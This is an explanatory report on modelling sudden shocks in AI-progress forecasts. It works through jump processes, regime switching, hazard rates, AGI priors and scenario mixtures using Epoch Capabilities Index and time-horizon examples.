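# Representing sudden events in quantitative forecasts of AI progress

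## Sudden events and what a forecast has to say about them

A quantitative forecast of AI progress estimates how capable AI systems will be at a future date, or when they will reach some level of ability. Most such forecasts fit a line to past measurements and extend it. This can work very well. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the curve, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020).

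A *shock* is a sudden event that moves AI progress, its inputs, or what people know about it away from the expected path. For example, a lab might release a model far better than the trend implied, or a government might cut off a supply of chips. The trend line then no longer fits the data.

OpenAI's release of o1 in December 2024 shows how far a sudden event can depart from a trend. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability. From March 2023 to February 2025, the record score among ordinary language models rose by about 6 points a year. That trend line gives a score of 134 for mid-December 2024, with a 90% interval from 129 to 139. On 17 December OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It scored 142.7, a level the line would not have reached until the spring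 of 2026. Epoch AI drew the line afterwards, using models up to February 2025. A forecaster at the time would have had fewer data points and a wider interval, but their trend line would have been very unlikely to pass through 142.7.

### A forecast is a distribution

A usable forecast is a probability distribution. A line alone can't be judged right or wrong, since almost no outcome falls exactly on it. The distribution can cover possible levels at a fixed date (how high will the best score be on 31 December?) or possible dates for a fixed level (when will a model first score above 180?).

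Epoch AI's line for the period since September 2024 comes with such a distribution. The line rises by 14 points a year. Based on data as of 1 September 2026, it gives 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. The interval's width has two sources. The index scores are themselves estimates, so Epoch's analysts refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the data, getting slightly different slopes and starting points. Individual models' scores also scatter around any line, so each of the 500 lines has a bell-shaped spread, and the final forecast averages the 500 distributions.

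Both sources concern a line with a constant slope. The calculation has no term for the chance that the slope changes next month, or that a single release produces a ten-point jump. Jump processes, regime switching and scenario mixtures are three ways to add one.

People who forecast by judgement seem to allow for a wider range of outcomes. On the prediction market Manifold, traders bet on the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In one snapshot from the spring, they put 28% on a score between 170 and 175, and 45% on something higher. The straight line gives about a 10% chance that a record model at the end of December exceeds 175. The comparison is loose, because the traders had less data and the market settles on whatever scale the index uses at the end of the year. The traders' wider range presumably allows partly for a surprise and partly for a change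 in the index.

### Three measures, and why the scale is logarithmic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. At that reliability, a system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

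Time horizons have grown by doubling, and this is why forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon H doubles every d months, then after t months

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d).

On an ordinary graph this curve hugs the floor for years and then turns into a wall, and the last two or three models dominate the picture. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H(0) + t/d,

which is a straight line with slope 1/d. A steady doubling time becomes a steady slope, and a faster one becomes a visible bend. There is a second benefit for anyone who studies shocks. An event that triples the time horizon lifts the line by the same distance whether the horizon was one minute or one day, so it is possible to compare events years apart.

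The *ECI* already behaves like a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI estimates it from many benchmarks, using a method that *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, identifies as item-response theory, the statistics behind many school tests. The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. The expected score is an S-shaped function of steepness × (ability − difficulty), so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about half marks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 6 points a year means a doubling about every ten months, 14 points a year means one about every four months, and o1's distance above the old line corresponds to a time horizon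 about three times as long.

According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the time horizon ties ability to a quantity people can interpret, while the ECI gives this up, which lets it combine many more benchmarks. A model's ECI score can also change when the model has not, because each new result changes the fit for all the scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier data and 153.1 in the September 2026 file. An apparent shock of one point may therefore reflect only this refitting.

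*Effective compute* measures an input, the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better method reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The log of effective compute is the sum of log physical compute and log algorithmic efficiency. An export control affects the first term and a research breakthrough affects the second, which makes the measure convenient for representing shocks to the supply of hardware.

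### Four kinds of shock

A **level jump** is a one-time gain or loss, after which progress continues at its old pace. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may be an example. Epoch AI found that it was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 on a version of the ECI built only from cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

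A record can only move when somebody releases a model, so even perfectly steady progress appears as a series of steps. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no later model has led for much more than three months. A step counts as a shock when it is large compared with the usual scatter around the trend line.

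A **change of pace** is a lasting change in the speed of progress. The standard example is from 2024, when the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast at about the time reasoning models appeared.

An **interruption** is a temporary halt or slowing, after which the old pace returns. The newsletter issue *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the US government had approved, and promised a wider release within weeks. Whether this was an interruption depends on what the forecast was about. It briefly delayed progress in the best model open to the public, but not in the best model in existence, since OpenAI had already built it.

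A **news shock** changes what forecasters know without changing what AI systems can do. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) pointed out on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had just disclosed an internal model with a score of 186.3 on the company's own version of the index. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 179.4. The disclosure did not make the internal model any better, but anyone who had taken the best public score for the true frontier now had to raise their estimate by about seven points. A reader replied that the figure was on trend. The shock was small for forecasters who had already assumed that labs hold back models of about that strength. The size of a news shock is the difference between what is disclosed and what each forecaster already believed.

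One event can be of several kinds. For example, the announcement of Mythos Preview was both a jump in what a model could do and news about what one company had built in private.

### Why the kind matters

Suppose a forecaster expects 6 points a year on the ECI, and one of three things happens today: a level jump of 8 points, a change of pace from 6 to 14 points a year, or a halt of six months. If the forecaster does nothing, the gap between reality and forecast develops like this:

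| Shock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump of 8 points | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Pace rises from 6 to 14 points a year | +8 | +16 | +24 |
| Six-month halt, then the old pace | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The first two rows are identical after one year, so a forecaster who looks only at the current level cannot tell a one-time jump from a change of pace. The two cases need different corrections. Raising the whole line by 8 points corrects the forecast permanently if there was a jump, but if the pace has changed, the forecast will be 8 points too low again a year later.

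Forecasts of dates diverge even more. At the old pace, a threshold 30 points away is five years off, and one 60 points away is ten years off. The level jump brings both forward by sixteen months. The faster pace brings the nearer one forward by almost three years and the farther one by almost six. Most of the dates people argue about, such as when systems will be able to do all AI research, depend on long extrapolations, so mistaking a change of pace for a jump is the more serious error. A forecaster who makes the opposite mistake and treats every strong release as a new trend will keep announcing accelerations that fade.

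Progress sped up after o1. If o1 had been only a one-time jump, with progress then continuing at the old pace, the record would have been about 152 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

### How to score a forecast that meets a surprise

A forecaster is *calibrated* if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. When a calibrated forecaster gives distributions over levels, a quarter of outcomes should land above their 75th percentile, and one in ten outside their 90% interval.

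Forecasts can be badly miscalibrated. The benchmark *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) has AI models forecast events in simulated worlds, including the strategy game FreeCiv and outbreaks of measles. If the models were well calibrated, at most 25% of outcomes would exceed their 75th percentiles. On average, between 56% and 85% did, depending on the world and how far ahead the models forecast, so their distributions were too low. In the measles world, the share generally rose as they forecast further ahead, from 60% at two weeks to 85% at twelve.

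A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative, though. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The *logarithmic score* measures both calibration and informativeness. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A probability of 100% scores 0, the maximum, while 50% scores −0.7, 10% scores −2.3, 1% scores −4.6, and 0% scores minus infinity. On average, forecasters score best when they report the probabilities they actually believe.

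Suppose two forecasters state the chance of a surprise release each year, and the first always says 1% while the second always says 10%. In each quiet year the first scores −0.01 and the second −0.11, so the first looks slightly better. In a year with a surprise, the first scores −4.6 and the second −2.3, and the first then needs about 24 quiet years to make up the difference. The 1% is close to a real case. On a rough reading of its interval, the old ECI line implied about a 1% chance, or a little less, of a score as high as o1's.

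Overestimating the chance of such events also hurts a forecaster's score. If they come once a century, a forecaster who says 10% every year will score worse in the long run than one who says 1%. The score therefore favours whoever has the frequency right, but a few years of data are little help in estimating how often rare events happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether the events a forecaster rates at 5% happen 5% of the time.

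### A known gap

Researchers saw the problem of sudden events early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote their 2020 agenda using the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of all the answers, and then rate them. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 replied, and 12 went on to score the proposed questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Simple extrapolation scored high, at 4.07 for importance and 4.40 for feasibility. The question of how to model AI progress scored slightly below average on both, at 3.76 and 3.21.

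When the team turned that question into a research topic, they singled out discontinuous progress as a challenge. They offered only a few starting points: the historical studies of the research group AI Impacts, an adaptation of Monte Carlo simulation (running a model many times with random inputs), and research on detecting sudden growth in the scientific literature. The experts gave their highest importance rating, 4.62, to finding out how to validate forecasts of AI progress.

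Five years later, the International AI Safety Report still called the evidence on discontinuous progress very limited. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues asked for monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, and for measurements more than once a year.

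## Jump processes and regime switching, with a worked example

To allow for sudden events, a forecaster has to add something random to the trend line. One option is a *jump process*, which represents jumps in level by adding sudden moves of random size at random times. Another is *regime switching*, which represents changes of pace by letting progress move between a few states, each with its own pace and its own probabilities of switching to the others.

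Jump processes and regime-switching models both need a *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. If the hazard rate is constant at λ a year, the chance of no event in t years is e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.3 a year, that is 74% for one year and 41% for three. The chance of at least one event in a year is 26%, slightly below 30%, because some years have more than one.

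### A trend with jumps

The standard jump model comes from finance. The Black–Scholes formula for the price of an option assumes that share prices move continuously, so a price can change only a little in a short enough interval. In *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, Merton (1976) objected that real share prices have far too many outliers to fit this assumption. He split price changes into small, continual movements caused by minor news and sudden jumps at random times caused by important news, such as the discovery of an oil well or the loss of a court case.

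The same model works for any measure of AI progress on a logarithmic scale:

X(t) = X(0) + μt + σW(t) + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N

Here X(t) is the level after t years and μ is the pace between jumps. The term σW(t) is ordinary noise, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ²t. N is the number of jumps so far. It follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, so the probability of exactly n jumps is e^(−λt) × (λt)^n / n!. Each jump J has a random size with mean m and standard deviation δ. The expected gain and its variance are

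mean = μt + λtm

variance = σ²t + λt(m² + δ²).

The expected total of the jumps is λtm, because there are λt jumps on average and their average size is m. The variance of that total has two sources. Variation in the size of the jumps contributes λtδ². Variation in their number contributes λtm², because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. Merton gives the variance for jumps that average out to no change, where only the δ² term remains. Surprise model releases mostly push in one direction, so for AI progress the m² term can easily be larger.

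We can also write down the whole distribution. If exactly n jumps occur and their sizes follow a bell curve, the total gain follows a bell curve with mean μt + nm and variance σ²t + nδ². The forecast is the average of these curves, weighted by the probability of each n. Merton's option price is likewise a weighted sum of Black–Scholes prices, one for each possible number of jumps.

A line fitted to a long record includes past jumps, so its slope estimates μ + λm, not μ. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year between jumps, and jumps of 8 points arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year. Over a long record, it will gain an average of 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 10.4 points a year. A forecaster who takes 10.4 as μ and then adds jumps will count the jumps twice and forecast 12.8 points a year. Merton avoids this by subtracting the average effect of the jumps from the trend.

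#### Why a wider interval is not enough

Widening a forecast's interval instead of modelling jumps works badly over short periods. For the same index without ordinary noise, the chance of a jump in the next month is about 2.5%, and the standard deviation of the month's gain is 1.3 points. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation puts the chance of an 8-point surprise at less than one in a billion. Merton makes the same point about option sellers who suffer large losses when a price jumps. No finite variance in the Black–Scholes formula would have protected them, so underestimating the variance does not fully explain their losses.

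Over long periods the problem shrinks, because many possible jumps add up to something like a bell curve. Over six years, the chance that the index gains more than 76 points is 11% under the jump process and 10% under a bell curve with the same mean and variance.

The variance is also hard to estimate from a short record. Merton notes that an investor who compares a period with jumps to a quiet one may conclude that the ordinary variance has changed, when the periods differ only in whether jumps happened to occur. Similarly, someone who measures the scatter around an AI trend during a quiet year will get an interval that is too narrow.

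The model also assumes that jumps arrive independently, so one jump does not help predict when the next will come. This assumption is doubtful for events that trigger others, such as a serious incident that leads to new restrictions.

### A trend that changes pace

The usual model of changing growth rates in economics comes from Hamilton's *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989). In this model, the economy moves at random between several states, each with its own average growth rate. The analyst can't observe the state directly, and has to estimate the probability of each state from the growth figures.

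Hamilton applied the model to US output after the Second World War and found repeated shifts between positive and negative growth, which correspond to expansions and recessions. A typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% loss of output, which is an interruption in the terms this report uses for AI progress.

#### The updating rule

The rule for working out the state is a repeated use of Bayes' theorem. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, sets it out for two states. In each period:

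1. Start with the probability of each state at the end of the previous period.
2. Allow for a switch. The probability of being in state j now is the sum, over every state i, of the probability of having been in i times the probability of moving from i to j.
3. Work out how likely the new observation would be in each state. With bell-shaped noise, this is the height of a bell curve centred on that state's average growth.
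4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 for each state, then divide by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an index gains an average of 8 points a year in a slow state and 15 in a fast one, with a standard deviation of 4 points in each. The index starts in the slow state, has a 26% chance each year of switching to the fast one, and never switches back. For simplicity, assume each state lasts for whole years. In the first year the index gains 16 points.

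| Step | Slow state | Fast state |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the gain | 74% | 26% |
| Relative likelihood of a 16-point gain | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Probability after seeing the gain | 29% | 71% |

One strong year raises the probability of the fast state from 26% to 71%. The chance of a further switch raises it to 79% before the second year's figure arrives. A second gain of 15 points would then raise it to 95%, while a gain of 8 points would lower it to 45%.

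The 45% should worry a forecaster because the model leaves out jumps. A single 8-point jump would produce exactly this pattern of 16 points in the first year and 8 in the second. In a model without jumps, the strong year can only be noise or the result of a switch, so the model still assigns almost even odds to a change of pace that may never have happened.

The method works well with enough data. According to Hamilton's survey, American output grew by about 4.5% a year in the quarters that the official dating committee classed as expansions, and 95% of those quarters were followed by another expansion quarter. A model fitted only to the growth figures produced very similar estimates. From 2005 Hamilton published the model's recession probabilities every quarter without revising them. They tracked the official dates closely, though each probability was for the previous quarter and so used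 one extra quarter of data.

But these estimates rest on many recessions. The ECI record used above starts in March 2023 and has one clear change of pace.

#### Does the fast state end?

Whether switches are reversible determines how far ahead the current state affects a forecast. In Hamilton's two-state model, expected growth k periods ahead is the long-run average plus a term that depends on the current state and shrinks by a constant factor with each period ahead. That factor is the probability of staying in the first state minus the probability of moving into it from the second.

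Suppose the index can also fall back from fast to slow with probability 26% a year. The factor is then 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, and the long-run average is 11.5 points a year. An index that is certainly in the fast state today should gain about 13.2 points next year and about 11.6 in the fifth year. If the switch is permanent, it should gain 15 points in both years. Two forecasters who agree that progress is fast now can therefore still disagree about most of the next decade if only one of them thinks the switch is permanent.

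We cannot settle this from the record until a fast period has ended at least once. It is also hard to tell from the record how many states there are. To compare a one-state model with a two-state model, statisticians would normally measure how much better the second fits and check the difference against a standard table. Hamilton's survey explains that the table does not apply here, because if there is really only one state, the switching probabilities have no true values for the estimates to approach.

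#### A single unknown break

A *break* is the date at which the trend in a data series changes. A model with one permanent break is a regime-switching model with two states and zero probability of returning to the first. The updating rule gives the probability that the break has already happened. Running the calculation backwards through the data then gives the probability that the break happened at each possible date.

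Analysts often try every possible break date, keep the one at which two straight lines fit best, and extend the second line. This describes the past well enough, but Hamilton points out that it leaves people unsure how to forecast. The method treats the past break as fixed and has no rule for when another might come. Extending the second line therefore amounts to assuming that the trend will not change again.

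One solution is to let each state lead to a new one, whose pace is drawn at random. The survey describes a version by Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann that uses the sizes and durations of past breaks to forecast future ones. This method requires data on several past breaks.

### The worked example

In this example, an index gains 8 points a year with no ordinary noise. Two forecasters both expect a surprise at a hazard rate of 0.3 a year, but they disagree about what kind.

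- **Model A (jumps):** each surprise adds 8 points at once, and the index then continues at 8 points a year.
- **Model B (switching):** the first surprise raises the pace from 8 to 15 points a year for good.

The numbers are round, but the two paces are close to those of the ECI, which rose 6 points a year before its break in 2024 and 14 points a year afterward.

For Model A, the formulas above are enough. Over three years the expected number of jumps is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

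mean = 8 × 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 31.2

variance = 0.9 × 8² = 57.6, so the standard deviation is 7.6.

In Model B, the gain is 8 points per year, plus 7 more for each year in the fast state. The expected time in the slow state is (1 − e^(−λt))/λ = 0.593/0.3 = 1.978 years out of three, which leaves 1.022 years in the fast state.

mean = 24 + 7 × 1.022 = 31.2

The variance needs the average of the *squared* time in the fast state, which is

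t² − 2t/λ + 2(1 − e^(−λt))/λ² = 9 − 20 + 13.187 = 2.187.

Subtracting 1.022² leaves 1.143, whose square root is 1.069 years. At 7 points a year, the standard deviation is 7.5.

After three years the two forecasts are nearly the same. They also give the same chance, 41%, that nothing unusual has happened and the index has gained exactly 24 points. The same arithmetic for other periods gives:

| Years ahead | Model A: mean | Model A: standard deviation | Model B: mean | Model B: standard deviation |
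|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 31.2 | 7.6 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 62.4 | 10.7 | 70.5 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 104.0 | 13.9 | 127.8 | 19.5 |

In Model A, jumps add 2.4 points to the expected gain every year. In Model B, the extra gain is small at first, because the switch has probably not happened yet, and if it has, it has had little time to have an effect. The extra gain later approaches 7 points a year. The curves happen to cross at about three years, and after that Model B's curve is higher by a growing margin.

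The models differ more in their tails than in their means. The chance of gaining at least 80 points in six years is 11% in Model A, where that requires at least four jumps. It is 35% in Model B, where a switch at any time in the first 17 months is enough.

#### What the record can tell

Suppose three years pass and the index has gained 32 points. Under Model A there has been one jump, while under Model B the pace changed about 14 months ago. Model A forecasts another 31.2 points over the next three years, for a total gain of 63. Model B forecasts another 45, for a total of 77, which is 14 points higher.

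If the index had gained only 24 points, both models would imply that no jump or regime switch had happened yet, and both would forecast a further gain of 31.2 points. So a three-year forecast barely depends on which model is right until the first surprise, but depends on it a great deal afterwards.

With no noise and a reading every day, anyone could see whether the line had a step or a bend in it. Real records have noise, and they move only when somebody releases a model. Put back the noise of 4 points a year, take one reading a year, and start with even odds between the two models. Using the yearly version of Model B from the updating example, the odds develop like this:

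| Yearly gains | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 15, 15 | 1.1 to 1 for switching | 2.4 to 1 for switching | 6 to 1 for switching |
| 16, 8, 8 | 1.1 to 1 for switching | 1.9 to 1 for jumps | 2.7 to 1 for jumps |

The year of the surprise provides almost no evidence about which model is right, because both predict such years about equally often. The pace of progress in the following years is better evidence, but it takes time to measure. Even after two ordinary years, the probability that the switching model is right is still more than one in four.

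A forecaster in this position should keep both models. They can weight each model's distribution by its current probability and revise the weights every year. The long-range forecast will be wide because the real uncertainty is large.

### How little one event reveals

Both forecasters in the example knew the hazard rate. In practice they would have to estimate it, often from a single event.

If a four-year record contains one break, the obvious estimate of the rate is 0.25 breaks a year. A forecaster can measure the uncertainty in that estimate by starting with a distribution over possible rates and updating it on the data. Forecasters with no other information often start with the *Jeffreys prior*, which for a rate λ is proportional to 1/√λ. Its advantage is that it gives the same answer whether the forecaster works in breaks per year or years per break.

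The probability of exactly one event in four years is proportional to λe^(−4λ). Multiplying by the prior gives

√λ × e^(−4λ),

which is a gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and rate 4. Its median is 0.30 breaks a year, the figure in the worked example. Its 90% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.98. At the lower end breaks come once in 23 years, and at the upper end almost every year. The chance of another break within three years is 12% at one end and 95% at the other.

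Uncertainty about the rate matters more than the choice between jumps and switching. With a rate of 0.3, the six-year forecasts of Models A and B differ by 8 points. Across the 90% interval for the rate, Model A's mean ranges from 50 to 95 points and Model B's from 53 to 83.

To include this uncertainty, the forecaster averages over all the possible rates. For Model A, the mean after six years rises from 62.4 to 66.0, because the distribution of rates has a long upper tail. The standard deviation rises from 10.7 to 19.0. A forecaster who treats the rate of 0.3 as known will therefore publish an interval little more than half as wide as it should be.

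The prior also makes some difference. If every rate is equally likely at the start, the interval becomes 0.09 to 1.19. More data would narrow the interval slowly. With ten breaks in forty years, the Jeffreys interval would be 0.14 to 0.41, and its upper end would still be almost three times its lower end. Nobody has forty years of comparable AI benchmark scores, which is one reason to look at how often other technologies have jumped.

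### A hazard rate for the arrival of AGI

The hardest case is an event that has never happened. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated a hazard rate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money.

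Davidson asks readers to imagine going into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the start of the field. Each year they hear how much work and computation went into AI, and whether AGI exists yet. What probability should they give to AGI arriving by a certain date?

A classic answer is Laplace's *rule of succession*. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as one try, the rule puts the chance of AGI at 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036. But it also implies that people in 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91% probability. Merely counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

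Davidson therefore replaces the rule with a more general one that has four inputs:

- the probability of success on the first try;
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast failures lower the estimate;
- the date from which to count failures;
- what counts as one try.

If the first try has probability 1/k and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance on the next try is

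1/(k + n/v).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains the framework, illustrates the role of v, the number of virtual successes. If the initial chance of success is 1 in 100, then after 100 failures it falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten, because ten virtual successes represent a much firmer initial belief.

The estimate falls for the same reason that a quiet period lowers the estimated rate of breaks. The true chance per try is constant in the model, but each failure makes a low chance more plausible.

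The first-try probability matters most. Davidson chose it by looking at comparable goals, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for a try lasting one calendar year. If the first-try probability is 1 in 300, with one virtual success and a start in 1956, the 64 years without AGI up to 2020 reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. The chance of AGI in the following 16 years is then 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

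Those 64 years of failure did little to lower the estimate, because someone who had always expected AGI to be hard would not have expected it by 2020. Davidson concludes that a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

#### Counting work instead of years

Davidson also replaces the yearly try with one for every 1% increase in the total research effort so far, or in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. The central estimate for 2036 then rises from 4% to 8% with research effort and to 15% with computation. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more tries than the same number of earlier years.

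These versions have a constant chance per try but a changing hazard rate per year. A surge in spending on computation raises the hazard rate, and an interruption in the supply of chips lowers it. This makes them more useful than versions based on calendar time for forecasts that include shocks to the inputs.

The overall forecast gives an initial weight of 30% to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

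#### What the framework leaves out

The imaginary, isolated forecaster never learns what AI systems can do. If each calendar year counts as one try at building AGI, the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI fell from 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 369 at the end of 2025, a period that included the releases of GPT-4 and o1. Each year without AGI lowers the estimate by about the same small amount, however much progress AI made that year.

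In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The omission now biases them downward, because the framework doesn't account for systems having moved closer to AGI.

The constant chance per try is also unrealistic if AGI requires several steps in sequence. The chance should then be tiny in the early years, rise to a peak and slowly decline. Davidson compared his framework with some such models and found that, after a few decades, their chances of success on the next try were within a factor of two of his framework's. But those models also assumed that nobody knows how many steps remain. A forecaster who has evidence about the remaining steps might want to put most of the probability into a particular twenty-year period, and the framework cannot represent that.

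One remedy is to let the hazard rate depend on measured progress. Hamilton's survey describes regime-switching models in which the switching probabilities depend on observed variables, with the same updating rule as before. A forecaster could make the yearly chance of AGI rise with the ECI or with time horizons, but would have to choose the shape of that relation by judgement because there is no past arrival of AGI to fit it to.

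## Scenario mixtures and conditional forecasts

Some events have never happened, so forecasters can't estimate their rate from past data. For example, no government has ever made every AI lab stop training new models for a year. A forecaster can still work out what progress would look like under such a pause and judge how likely the pause is.

People use the word "scenario" for three different things:

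- A **narrative scenario** describes a possible future without giving it a probability.
- A **scenario mixture** gives each of several distinct futures a probability and averages their distributions.
- A **conditional forecast** holds only under a stated condition, such as no deliberate slowdown.

A narrative scenario can contain precise numbers without giving a probability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the accelerating one, the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling comes 10% faster than the last. The paper doesn't give this future a probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast in 2030.

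### The mixture formula

Suppose that exactly one of the scenarios S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ will happen. The overall probability of an outcome x is then

P(x) = P(S₁) × P(x | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(x | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(x | Sₙ).

P(S₁) is the *weight* of the first scenario, and P(x | S₁) is the forecast conditional on that scenario. The formula works only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen, so that the weights add up to 100%.

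Take the index from the worked example, which gains 8 points a year, and suppose a forecaster sees three possible futures:

| Scenario | Weight | Gain after 3 years | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues at 8 points a year | 52% | 24 | 12.5 |
| 15 points a year from the start | 38% | 45 | 17.1 |
| No progress in year one, then 8 points a year | 10% | 16 | 1.6 |
| **Mean** | | | **31.2** |

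The mean gain is 31.2 points, as in the jump process and the switching model, but none of the three scenarios leads to a gain near 31. A forecaster who is unsure which of two trends will hold and publishes the midpoint has the same problem. It is better to publish the possible outcomes with their weights.

The mean is especially misleading for forecasting dates. The mean gain passes 30 points after about 2.9 years, but the chance that the index has gained 30 points by then is only 38%, because only the fast scenario reaches 30 points that early.

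If scenario i has weight wᵢ, mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, and the overall mean is m, the variance of the mixture is

variance = sum of wᵢsᵢ² + sum of wᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

The first sum is the average uncertainty within the scenarios, and the second is the spread between them. Here each scenario has a single outcome, so all the uncertainty is between scenarios, and the standard deviation is 11.1 points. Ordinary noise of 4 points a year within each scenario would raise it to 13.1 points.

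Without noise, the mixture's standard deviation grows to 21.1 points after six years, compared with 10.7 for the jump process and 14.3 for the switching model. Jumps partly average out over time, since an unlucky year can follow a lucky one. In the mixture, the pace is fast for all six years or for none, so the scenarios keep diverging.

### Updating the weights

At the end of the first year, the forecaster measures a gain of 14 points, with a standard error of 4. The forecaster then updates the weights with Bayes' theorem, as in regime switching but without the step for a possible switch.

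| | Trend | Fast | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Expected gain in year one | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| Relative likelihood of measuring 14 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.002 |
| Product | 0.169 | 0.368 | 0.0002 |
| Weight after | 31% | 69% | 0.04% |

The weight on the fast scenario rises from 38% to about 69%, and the mean gain over the full three years rises from 31.2 to 38.4 points. The measurement is only 1.5 standard errors above the old trend, which alone would not convince many people that the trend had broken. It moves the weights this much because it is three times as likely in the fast scenario, which already had substantial weight.

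A halt now has almost no probability in the forecast. That is correct for a halt in year one, which evidently did not happen. But a halt in year two may be as likely as before, and the mixture has no scenario for it. A model with a hazard rate automatically includes the risk each year, while a forecaster using a mixture has to remember to add new scenarios.

### Where the weights come from

If similar events have happened before, forecasters can use a hazard rate to calculate a scenario's weight. For example, a rate of about 0.105 a year gives a 10% chance of a halt within a year. More often, they have to use judgement to set the weight.

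In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI professionals, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). The survey described three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

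Progress could easily be slow in robotics and rapid in software, and it would then be unclear which scenario had happened. So the researchers asked people to forecast which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match. That way, exactly one scenario counts as having happened, as the mixture formula requires. The researchers also checked that each person's weights added up to 100% and that the conditional forecasts did not contradict the overall one. They invited anyone whose answers failed these checks to revise them.

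On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Yet their median forecast for US economic growth up to 2030 was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%. The formula helps to explain this, because the median forecast in the rapid scenario was 3.3%, but with a weight of 14% it adds little to the overall figure. For that figure to be 2.5%, growth in the other two scenarios must average about 2.4%. This is approximate because the published figures are medians across different people. The economists expected AI to improve a lot but thought even large improvements would take a long time to affect the economy.

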